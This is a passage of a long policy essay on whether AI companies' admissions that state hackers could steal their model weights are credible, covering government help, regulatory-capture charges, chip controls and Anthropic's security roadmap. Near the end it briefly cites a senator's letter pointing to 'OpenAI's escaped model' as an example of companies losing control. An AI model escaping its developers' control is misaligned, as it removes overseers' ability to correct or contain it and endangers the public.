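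Seven months later, in February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The dispute wasn't about theft, but it exposed a weakness in Anthropic's requests. The company had asked Washington to reward good security with federal contracts, and a company can't earn that reward once the government stops buying from it. Classified channels could close just as abruptly. A state attacker would have had no reason to stop targeting Anthropic during the dispute.

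*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, made it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. But most of the order is about defending government systems and critical infrastructure from hackers who use AI. The table compares the order with the requests.

| Request | What the companies asked for | What the June 2026 order provides |
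|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Classified reports on attackers | A clearinghouse for software flaws, but no channel for reports on who is attacking AI companies |
| Vetting and clearances | Faster clearances for staff and facilities | Nothing |
| Shared standards | Security standards for AI computer clusters; joint research | Classified tests of how well models can hack, but no security standard for developers |
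| Money | Rewards through government purchasing; research support | A check on whether existing grants can fund AI tools that find software flaws |
| Binding rules | A compulsory security programme (Anthropic, 2026) | A voluntary scheme and no authority for compulsory licensing |

Under the voluntary scheme, developers can give the government access to their models most capable of hacking for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects US government secrets, decides which models qualify. The order sets cybersecurity and insider-risk conditions for that access, but it does not require the companies to meet any such conditions on their own premises, where the weights are kept.

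In his June essay, Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step and said Anthropic wanted the government to go further. The government's role grew over the following months, mostly out of public view. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August the administration was developing secret safety measures with the companies, while lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc". According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, the NSA's deputy director said later that month that the agency wanted access to all AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the testing.

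VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared China could steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them paused.

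This supports the view that the limit is real, because officials outside the companies were also worried about theft. Those officials had access to secret intelligence and, unlike Amodei, had no company to promote. The account doesn't show how likely they thought a theft was, and they had other reasons to fear research that could break encryption. They also asked the companies to pause the work, which suggests that the government couldn't make the companies' systems safe at short notice, since it could have offered to do that instead. A mathematical result is also as hard to contain as an algorithmic secret.

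Trump has since chosen Jay Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Task Force". VandeHei attributes the choice partly to the NSA's hidden role in AI safety. At the end of November 2026, Feldman and colleagues were still urging the president to treat the labs' security as a national responsibility.

Britain has a direct interest because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models with the developers' agreement, and Anthropic's 2025 submission cited its joint exercises with the British and American institutes. In January 2025 the British government also published a code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI, which, like the American scheme, is voluntary. The National Security Act 2023 had already strengthened deterrence by making it a crime,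 punishable by up to 14 years in prison, to steal trade secrets for a foreign power.

### Governments lose secrets too

Schneider put this objection to Amodei in 2025, and Amodei did not answer it. Lohn's testimony mentions one of the government's embarrassing failures, the theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which the government disclosed in 2015. The thieves took information on about 21.5 million people, including security clearance applications.

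That theft is a particular problem for any plan that relies on clearances. Clearance forms list people's debts, foreign relatives and past troubles, which a foreign intelligence service would want to know before approaching someone. If thousands of AI researchers filled them in, another breach could help a foreign government recruit them. Clearances don't guarantee loyalty either. Edward Snowden had one when he copied a large collection of NSA documents in 2013.

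One reply is that only failures make the news, which fits Nevo's view that some secrets have held. An agency that loses personnel files may still protect its codes well, because it doesn't protect everything equally. The argument is sound, but it supports only the claim that governments can protect some things, and outsiders can't check how many.

A better reply is that most of the requests don't involve giving the government any secrets it could lose. If the NSA tells Anthropic that a foreign intelligence service has found a flaw in Anthropic's login software, Anthropic can fix it without its weights leaving the company. The help has to be accurate and timely, but it can be both even if the NSA has lost plenty of its own secrets.

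The reply fails when the help requires another copy of the model. OpenAI has proposed custom models for national security work and said they would probably require weights on government premises. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and that a better-protected government site has a 5% chance. If the two risks are independent, adding the second copy raises the chance of at least one theft from 10% to 14.5%, even though the government site is safer than the company. Help with testing is safer when officials use the model through an interface and the weights stay with the company.

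### The price of government help

Government help could also lead to government control of the companies. If an AI company's security is not a private business decision, as Feldman and colleagues argue, then somebody in government has to make that decision. Security affects whom a company can hire, where it can build data centres, which research it can pursue and when it can release a model.

The events of 2026 give this objection some force. The June order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licensing system. By December, VandeHei was comparing the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reporting that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of those models. A company can find it hard to leave a voluntary scheme when the agency asking for access also supplies its threat intelligence, and when other parts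 of the government can cancel its contracts. The June export-control order that froze the release of Anthropic's strongest models showed how much power the administration already had.

VandeHei considers the response to the encryption findings smart and proactive. Those who want government help argue that a company that can't protect a dangerous result from China has a weak claim to decide alone whether to produce it. They also argue that if an authoritarian government stole a frontier model, neither the company nor an elected government could control what happened next, and that this may be worse than some interference from Washington.

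In the June essay, Amodei argues for limits on both sides, writing that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully "to either governments or companies". He would let the government block models only over four specific risks and would guard against political favouritism in how it uses that power. To achieve this, Anthropic's framework suggests that an agency might have to go to court before restricting a model, act only on a fixed list of violations and treat all equally capable models alike, and that developers could seek an expedited review by a judge.

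These safeguards would constrain a regulator using the powers in Anthropic's proposed law. They wouldn't stop a president from ordering agencies to drop a company, and would do little against a private request from an intelligence agency. Separating the sources of government help might protect companies more. If NIST wrote the security standards, and a law guaranteed threat warnings to every developer that met them, a company could disagree with the Defense Department about weapons and still be warned about spies. None of the companies asked for such a guarantee in March 2025, when their relations with the new administration were still untested.

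## The view that the statements serve the companies' interests

Nearly everything the companies asked Washington for would also help their business, so sceptics suspect that their leaders stand to gain if officials believe what they say about spies. The possible gains include rules that smaller rivals would struggle to follow, tighter limits on selling chips to China, status as a national asset, public money for security, and a ready excuse if a breach occurs.

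The best-known critics, though, have attacked the companies' general warnings about AI and the laws they propose, and few have disputed the admissions about theft. Someone can think that Amodei exaggerates the dangers of AI and still agree that a state could steal Claude's weights. Andreessen mocks the case for secrecy, but he has also compared the labs' security to Swiss cheese.

### Rules that burden smaller rivals

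Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to suit itself. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that firms often do this subtly and that it need not be corrupt.

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Fortune (2025) reported that month that the investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm has invested in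 Anthropic, had called the company "one of the good guys".

The quarrel resumed in August 2026 on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that another investor, Gavin Baker, passed on a second-hand claim that Amodei expected Anthropic to become perhaps the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this nonsense. Sacks repeated the charge of capture.

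In a reply on X, Amodei rejected the idea that AI must either be concentrated in a few hands through regulation or distributed widely. He said Anthropic had tried hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. He also endorsed a central regulator modelled on FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026).

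Sacks called such an agency a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. He predicted long queues of models awaiting approval, while China carried on without such delays. According to the technology site TechFeed, Sacks also cited the economist George Stigler, who described how an industry acquires regulation and runs it mainly for its own benefit, with the public too dispersed to resist. Sacks added that Anthropic had hired several of the Biden administration's AI officials.

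Anthropic's 2026 proposals partly address this charge by exempting smaller developers, including new start-ups. A company just over the revenue threshold might still find the duties hard to meet. Suppose a compulsory security programme cost $50 million a year. That is 10% of the $500 million in revenue at which the duties can begin, but less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which had reached $65 billion by August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites. Anthropic proposes scaling the programme to the damage a theft could do, which should reduce the burden on companies with weaker models. Kahn accepts that big firms comply more easily, but points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

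Open models are a harder case because a developer can't guard weights it publishes. While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun repeatedly complained that the companies' statements served their own interests. In October 2023 he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" for regulatory capture. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude to automate break-ins, he said people were using "dubious studies" to frighten the public and get open models regulated out of existence. That report was about spies misusing Claude, and LeCun was not disputing that spies could steal it. Amodei has since said he favours rules that leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks.

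Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, complained in June 2025 that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this. According to TechFeed, Huang later organised a letter supporting open models, and Baker said that nearly every major company except Anthropic had signed it. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, so it gains when there are more developers.

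Some researchers expect the opposite of what Sacks describes. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain advanced AI, predicts that AI companies will lobby against restraint, as they already do against current attempts at regulation. OpenAI's 2025 request for an exemption from state laws fits that prediction better than the charge of regulatory capture.

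An admission about theft would also be an odd way to capture a regulator. If Congress responded by requiring protection against theft by states, Anthropic would be among the companies breaking the law, according to its own August report. A more plausible charge is that Anthropic's proposed rules would burden it less than a company that has disclosed little. The rules would punish a company for failing to test or report, but not for weak security, and Anthropic already publishes more about its security gaps than its rivals do.

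### Chip export controls

In May 2025, after Anthropic had argued for stricter chip controls, Nvidia responded that American firms should "focus on innovation and rise to the challenge" instead of telling "tall tales" about smuggling. Nvidia was implying that Anthropic wanted the government to hold back competitors it ought to beat. Nvidia loses sales to every such control, but Anthropic does gain from them, because a shortage of chips slows down Chinese developers, who compete with it on price and give many of their models away.

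Warnings about theft can support the case for export controls on chips, because if China is going to learn the methods anyway, chips are the main thing the United States can still deny it. Amodei asked for both help against theft and chip controls in his March 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations.

However, his main argument for controls there was that more chips always produce a better model, which does not depend on anyone having stolen algorithmic secrets. He also made two other points that don't depend on theft. According to CFR's transcript, he thought the main Chinese chip maker was about four years behind Nvidia, and said he had supported controls for several years, since before DeepSeek's success.

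Admitting that theft is easy can weaken the case for chip controls, because a government that steals a finished model needs far fewer chips to run it than it would need to train one. The controls are most useful if theft is a serious threat that the United States can still reduce, which is how Anthropic describes it.

Zuckerberg also wants the controls to continue. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, he says they have succeeded in slowing foreign labs. Meta, like Anthropic, gains when foreign competitors have fewer chips, and Zuckerberg makes the argument without mentioning stolen weights. An American AI company can therefore pursue this interest without admitting any weakness in its own security.

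The two chief executives disagree about distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Zuckerberg defends "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe". *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) notes that Meta has struggled to keep up with those rivals. A company that is behind has more to gain from distillation than the leaders do.

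Anthropic's position on chips also conflicts with some of its commercial interests. The company depends on Nvidia's products, and Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it. Amodei was still calling for tighter chip controls eight months later.

### The standing of a national asset

Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, writes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that officials and AI firms "strategically wield national-security rhetoric" to argue that rules would slow the country down in the AI race. Abiri's examples include OpenAI's and Google's submissions to the White House in March 2025. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently appealed to "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies are doing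 necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests.

A company that officials see as part of the nation's defences can expect faster permits for data centres, government contracts and a sympathetic hearing when lawmakers draft rules. Talk of spies helps create that impression because it implies that the company has something worth stealing. When Amodei spoke of $100 million secrets, he was admitting a weakness, but he was also telling an influential audience that companies like his owned something extremely valuable.

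Sacks thinks Anthropic spreads fear of AI to obtain regulation, while Abiri thinks companies spread fear of China to avoid it. Each may be right about a different company. OpenAI's 2025 submission, which warned about China and asked for relief from state laws, fits Abiri's description. Anthropic's proposals don't, since they would add federal duties. Abiri argues that deregulation makes a country less safe, using a framework from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony that sorted AI's dangers into near, medium and long term.

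Admitting that models could be stolen is also awkward for anyone who wants companies to be allowed to race. Abiri argues that technical leads are too brief to justify giving up safety rules, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If China can steal the leading model, the lead may be even briefer. Zuckerberg, who wants the government not to delay releases, writes that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". His argument would be weaker if he also said that a competitor could copy the model in the first week.

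Officials who believe a company holds a national asset may also decide to control it, as happened in June 2026, when an export-control order froze the release of Anthropic's strongest models.

### Public money for a private cost

None of Sacks, LeCun, Huang or Abiri accuses the companies of exaggerating the threat of theft to get taxpayers to pay for their security. The nearest dispute was about data centres. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for the company's borrowing, then withdrew the remark. Sacks responded that there would be no federal bailout for AI.

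It is still natural to suspect this motive. Security costs a company money and slows its researchers, so the company saves when a government takes over part of the job. The companies asked for little cash to protect themselves, but cash is a poor measure of the benefit, because no company could buy an intelligence agency's reports.

The reply is that theft would also harm people who don't own shares in the company. Suppose, with invented figures, that a theft would cost the company $2 billion and the rest of the country $8 billion, and that a $500 million security measure would cut the chance of theft from 30% to 10%. The measure would save the company $400 million on average, which is less than its price, so the company wouldn't buy it. But it would save the country as a whole $2 billion on average, so it would still be worth buying.

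This shows that the public has a reason to step in, but not that the public should pay. The government could contribute the missing $100 million, or it could pass a law requiring the company to pay for everything. A company that stresses the national harm but asks only for help has chosen the option that costs it less. Anthropic's 2026 framework would also make a security programme compulsory, which makes the suspicion less persuasive in its case. The suspicion fits OpenAI's 2025 submission better, because OpenAI wanted classified intelligence and a voluntary partnership.

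### Lower expectations before a breach

A company that has said for years that a determined state would get past its security can later say that it warned everyone. Calling a safeguard impossible can also make it easier to drop a promise to build it, which may have been a motive for version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. The named critics don't make this accusation, but it needs an answer because any company that expects its security to fail would benefit from having an excuse.

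An early admission is a seriously flawed excuse, though, because it proves that the company knew about the danger. Someone harmed by the theft could ask why Anthropic kept training stronger models after its chief executive said in 2023 that a state could steal them. In a negligence case, evidence that a company foresaw the harm usually helps the person suing.

Warnings to investors present a similar problem. A warning in a company's filings can protect it from claims that it hid a risk, but not if the warning describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 a US appeals court allowed investors to pursue such a claim against Facebook, which had told them that its users' data might be misused even though it knew that the firm Cambridge Analytica had already misused some. Amodei's remark that spies "may be succeeding" would look misleading if Anthropic had known at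 the time that they were.

### Zuckerberg's letter

On 23 July 2024, Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter that accompanied the release of Llama 3.1, then Meta's largest open model. He argued that closing American models, as some people wanted, would not keep them from China. America's adversaries were good at espionage, he wrote, "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy", and most technology companies were far from making it hard. He predicted that if every model were closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the best ones, while start-ups, universities and small businesses missed out.

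The thumb drive is a fair example if the thief is an insider. A model with 816 billion weights, stored at one byte each, is slow to send over a network, but copying it to a drive that writes a gigabyte a second takes less than 14 minutes.

Zuckerberg and Amodei thus started from much the same premise. Amodei concluded that companies should guard their weights and secrets more closely and that the government should limit China's access to chips. Zuckerberg concluded that companies might as well publish their weights.

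Neither conclusion follows from the premise alone. Even if a particular state were 90% likely to steal a closed model, keeping the model closed would deny it to criminals and terrorists who can't break in, and might delay the state. Publishing the model gives it to everyone at once, so Zuckerberg also needs to show that wide access does little harm. He argued in the letter that institutions with a lot of computing power could keep small bad actors in check, and he makes a similar argument in the 2026 essay. Amodei needs to show that better security would stop or slow enough thefts to be worth the cost.

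Each conclusion also suited the company behind it. Meta earns its money from advertising, and Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models "isn't our business model". Meta could give its weights away, gain from other developers' improvements and make business harder for rivals that charged for access to their models. Anthropic was one of those rivals, and publishing Claude's weights would have destroyed its main source of income.

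When two people with opposing interests agree on a fact, it becomes somewhat more believable, because neither one's interest fully explains the agreement. The support is limited here because the claim was useful to both of them. Zuckerberg was also describing technology companies in general, so he conceded nothing specific about Meta.

Meta's later conduct suggests that a company's interests affect when its leaders mention theft. Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) says the company then gave priority to new models that it could keep private and charge for. In the August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg promised to resume releasing some open models, but did not repeat the argument that closed weights are easy to steal.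 That argument would now count against Meta's decision to keep its best weights private.

Meta's current policy is to publish good models but not its best ones. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, under a permissive licence. On 12 October it introduced its most capable models, which it offers only through its own service (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Three days later it published the weights of a less advanced model with 816 billion parameters (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The licence limits some commercial use. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that for security and performance reasons Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

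Meta now has weights worth stealing, so the question Patel put to Amodei in 2023 applies to it too. In his essay, Zuckerberg also proposes that frontier companies give the government unfinished versions of their models during training, so that officials can prepare for new dangers. If officials received the weights and not just access to the models, every handover would create another copy to protect from theft.

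Critics have questioned Zuckerberg's motives as well. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* describes the future he imagines as mainly good for Meta.

### How much weight an interested statement deserves

A statement can be true even if the speaker has a motive for making it. A locksmith who says that a cheap lock is easy to pick may want to sell a better one, and the lock may still be easy to pick. But the motive does change how strong the statement is as evidence, which depends on how much more likely the speaker is to make it when it is true than when it is false.

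Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a company can't stop a top state attacker, and then hears its chief executive say that it can't. The table uses invented figures for three kinds of speaker.

| Speaker | Chance of saying it if true | Chance of saying it if false | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain | 40% | 2% | 95% |
| Has something to gain | 60% | 30% | 67% |
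| Would say it in any case | 60% | 60% | 50% |

A listener who starts at 50% is still at 50% after hearing even the most cynical speaker, because a motive can make a statement worthless as evidence but can't make it evidence for the opposite.

Some parts of a statement can also deserve more weight than others. At CFR, Amodei said that spies might be getting the secrets and, almost immediately afterwards, that the government should help. The request for help clearly serves Anthropic. The admission is less flattering, and a company that only wanted help could have described the threat without suggesting that spies were already succeeding. His 2023 answer to Patel served Anthropic even less, since he judged its defences at the time inadequate.

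Courts apply similar reasoning when they allow some second-hand statements as evidence because the speaker was admitting something damaging. People seldom make damaging admissions unless they believe them. But an admission is convincing only if making it harms the speaker, preferably more if it is false than if it is true.

A company that says its security is weak can lose customers' trust. A company with excellent security would lose more by saying this than one with poor security, because it would give up a selling point, while an attacker might soon expose the other company's weakness anyway. Hassabis's praise for Google's defences shows how readily a company can use strong security to its advantage.

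But Anthropic doesn't seem to have lost much business because of the admissions. By the figures Kahn cites, its revenue in August 2026 was running at more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. It might have grown faster if Amodei had kept quiet, but there is no sign that customers fled. Most of them probably worry more about their own data than about whether China can copy Claude.

The political damage is easier to see. On 10 August, US senator Sanders (2026) wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg that their companies were "losing control" of their technology, and cited OpenAI's escaped model as an example. The letter was about runaway AI, not theft, but it shows how a politician can use one company's known failures to criticize the whole industry.

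Attackers learn little from a general admission. A government with a thousand hackers on a project already knows that it might succeed, and hearing Amodei say so doesn't help it decide where to start. Details would be far more useful to it, which is why Anthropic redacts the caveats on its security controls. The general admissions that attract the most attention are therefore also among the least risky for a company to make.

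Amodei has pointed to Anthropic's actions as evidence of its good faith. Froman suggested to him at CFR that a cynic would call the company's talk of its mission "all marketing". Amodei answered that Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for about six months, just before ChatGPT came out, because it wasn't sure the model was safe and didn't want to start a race. He also said it had spent years studying the inner workings of models when the research had no commercial value. A company that gives up a head start in a new market sacrifices more for its reputation than one that gives a frank interview. However, neither example is about security, and both rest on Amodei's own account.

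Specific admissions about security harm a company more than general ones. When Anthropic reported that contractors had used a restricted model for about two weeks before it noticed, it gave customers, regulators and competitors a particular failure to hold against it. It gained little in Washington, because the culprits were data labellers and no foreign government was involved.

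## The view that the companies could do more than they say

A company can be honest about its weak security and still be responsible for it. When a chief executive says that the company can't stop an attack by a state, the obstacle may be technical, or the company may have decided not to spend the money or time, or accept the inconvenience, that stopping it would require. DasSarma said in 2022 that a company could have protected itself from the iPhone attack by having no phones. That was possible, but hardly any company would accept it.

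Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who had earlier held a senior post at the NSA, said in the Financial Times on 4 December 2026 that the labs "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to" (quoted in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that she saw a mismatch between what the labs say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity. Her remarks appeared alongside ratings that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's third security level.

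Neuberger's judgement is worth having because she knows what a state's hackers can do. But neither account gives a figure for what either company spends, so outsiders can't check the comparison. Anthropic said in August that it was investing heavily in better security, though that could still be too little.

Others had criticised the companies' security earlier. The Washington Times (2024) reported in June 2024 that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found some leading labs' defences against espionage pitiful. At the time, Anthropic could still argue that it was small, but on 19 November 2026 it joined the stock market after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

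### Why a company stops spending too soon

A company can underspend on security without being careless, because much of the harm from a theft falls on other people. If a foreign military used stolen weights to break into power stations, the people left without electricity would suffer most of the harm.

The table extends the earlier invented example, in which a theft costs the company $2 billion and everyone else $8 billion, to successive levels of security spending. Each step costs more and achieves less than the one before.

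| Annual security spending | Chance of theft in the year | Spending plus the company's expected loss | Spending plus everyone's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | $1.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| $100 million | 30% | $0.7 billion | $3.1 billion |
| $300 million | 15% | $0.6 billion | $1.8 billion |
| $700 million | 5% | $0.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
| $1.5 billion | 2% | $1.54 billion | $1.7 billion |

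The company does best by spending $300 million and accepting a 15% chance of theft. The country would do best if the company spent $700 million. The extra $400 million would save the company only $200 million on average, but it would save the company and everyone else a combined $1 billion.

If the company spent $300 million on security, the chief executive could truthfully say that it spends a fortune and still can't rule out a theft, without mentioning that it could have cut the risk to 5%. However, some risk remains even at the level of spending that is best for the country, because the last step, to $1.5 billion, costs more than it saves. A company that admits to some risk therefore hasn't necessarily neglected its security.

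A company's own expected loss from a theft also depends on whether anyone finds out about it. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, argued in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that victims never detect most state attacks. His evidence was that most of the names on leaked NSA target lists don't appear in public reports of breaches. A company loses no customers or reputation over a theft that nobody notices, so it has less reason to pay for preventing one. Ladish thought in February 2024 that commercial incentives might lead companies to reach SL3, and some to reach SL4, but not SL5.

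OpenAI's behaviour in 2025 fits this account. The company tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff, and sped up this work after DeepSeek released R1 that January, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relied on a Financial Times report with unnamed sources. OpenAI had known since the break-in of 2023 that outsiders could reach its internal discussions, but it appears to have moved faster once a competitor threatened its business. Stricter vetting does little, however, to prevent distillation, which is what DeepSeek was accused of.

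### Rules, subsidies and liability

A government could get the company to spend $700 million by paying a little over half of the extra $400 million, or by requiring the spending. The calculation therefore supports regulation as well as public help.

The government could instead make the company liable for all the harm a theft does. A company that faced the whole $10 billion loss would choose to spend $700 million, and no official would have to work out the right amount. But liability has little effect on thefts that nobody detects, or on damage greater than the company could pay for.

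Some proposals don't rely on liability alone. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, says that companies decide for themselves how much protection is enough and too often base that decision on profit. Under the proposal, federal agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department does with nuclear facilities, and set safeguards for each level. Independent examiners working inside the companies would check the safeguards.

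Rules have an advantage over subsidies when security takes time as well as money. If a company loses a month of research by isolating its networks, a grant can't undo the delay, but a rule that applies to every American developer delays its domestic rivals equally. Subsidies can also pay for things a company would have done anyway, since the company knows much more about its plans than the government does.

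But a rule can't create equipment that doesn't exist. Some of what SL5 requires was not for sale when RAND wrote its report, and each company has a reason to wait for another to pay for developing it. Public money is well suited to funding that work. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes both regulation and public support. Companies would have to meet a minimum level of security strong enough to stop the attackers in RAND's fourth class, and the US government would give them technical and financial help. The minimum would also apply to models that companies use only internally.

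Amodei has come to favour blocking the training or release of models whose safeguards haven't kept up. In his November 2026 essay, he preferred this to limiting the computing power that companies devote to AI research, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Under such a rule, poor security would delay a company's next model, so companies would have an incentive to spend on security in order to move faster. Anthropic's own policy had a similar effect until version 3.0.

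The companies have also moved towards Neuberger's view that governments should compel them. OpenAI asked for a purely voluntary partnership in 2025, but its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* now says governments should require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. The same sentence extends the duty to users and to companies that host or deploy models, but it doesn't specify which attackers a developer must be able to stop. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's 2026 framework would let Congress override state laws only with federal rules that are at least as strict.

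Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that voluntary commitments are a start but that real security will take enforceable standards and independent oversight.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of nonbinding targets introduced with version 3.0, is the best public evidence of how the company divides its effort. Anthropic records each change to the targets and usually explains it. The roadmap's security goals include "moonshot" projects, which explore extreme forms of protection, and a long list of more ordinary improvements titled "Leveling up across the board".

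On 2 April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had chosen two moonshots and started work on both. One was a mock research environment, to find out how its staff would work under extreme security. The other, then called provable inference, was a way to check that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. This could expose tampering and might make it harder for a thief to disguise stolen data as ordinary answers.

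On 5 May, Anthropic postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September. It wanted to use the resources for the general hardening, which it expected to improve safety more. It also said that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

By 19 October Anthropic had built the prototype. It said it had tried out its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security practices and looked into which systems would take longest to adapt to a network cut off from the internet. Most of the effort went into running workloads in these environments to measure how much they would reduce productivity. Anthropic hadn't concentrated on matching physical security, "in favor of other work". It had begun putting the necessary controls into its real systems, and planned to run some models in isolated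 environments soon.

The other moonshot also produced a prototype, which runs on the systems that serve Anthropic's models. As part of that work, Anthropic began attaching digital signatures to all model output that moves between its internal systems. The signatures have so far caught one rare, harmless fault.

Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of the general hardening improvements on its list by 1 July 2027. In October it added physical security at data centres, because it is building more of its own.

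Some of this record supports Neuberger. Anthropic chose in May to delay one security project in favor of another, although it was earning tens of billions of dollars a year. This was sensible, since an isolated research network is of limited use if an attacker can get in through an ordinary weakness elsewhere. Still, Anthropic could have taken resources from building its next model instead of choosing between two security projects.

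It did that six months later. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Amodei announced in late November that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from training and running models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, having already moved dozens in recent months. Some of these people may know little about keeping out spies, and Rojas doesn't say how many went to security. But Anthropic evidently had skilled staff it could reassign once its leaders decided to.

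The dates are also awkward for Anthropic, which wrote in the roadmap that its models could plausibly speed up the work of top research teams dramatically as soon as early 2027. It expected to have met most of its goals by then, but the hardening of its systems is due months later. If it considered the risk of theft urgent enough, it could hold back its models until the hardening was finished.

Other parts of the record support Anthropic. It kept working on isolated networks when it could have used its doubts about them as a reason to stop. Running workloads in a prototype is also much easier than moving a whole company onto one, which would require Anthropic to change its data centres, its suppliers and the way its staff work. Some of those changes take a long time however much it spends.

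Whether Anthropic could do more than it says depends largely on what it meant by "feasible". It may have meant that nobody could build an adequate isolated network in two years, or that it could build one but would fall too far behind while using it. The October tests suggest the second meaning, at least in part, because Anthropic would have had little reason to measure how much an impossible arrangement would reduce productivity. Its update gives no figure for the reduction.

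### What stronger security would cost

The few public estimates are rough, and most concern SL5. Ladish guessed in 2024 that reaching it would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, and warned that the guess was poorly calibrated. Ladish also cited RAND as saying that some of the necessary research and development might take as long as five years.

A third of a frontier developer's budget is now billions of dollars a year. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure alone, and a third of that is about $13 billion. But the share has probably fallen as budgets have grown. A third of the $433 million that Anthropic spent on computing in 2023 was about $144 million, which is less than 0.4% of $40 billion. Some costs, such as designing a secure chip, hardly depend on how many chips the company uses. Others, such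 as buying the chips and guarding the buildings, rise with every new data centre. The share today could therefore be almost anywhere between 0.4% and a third.

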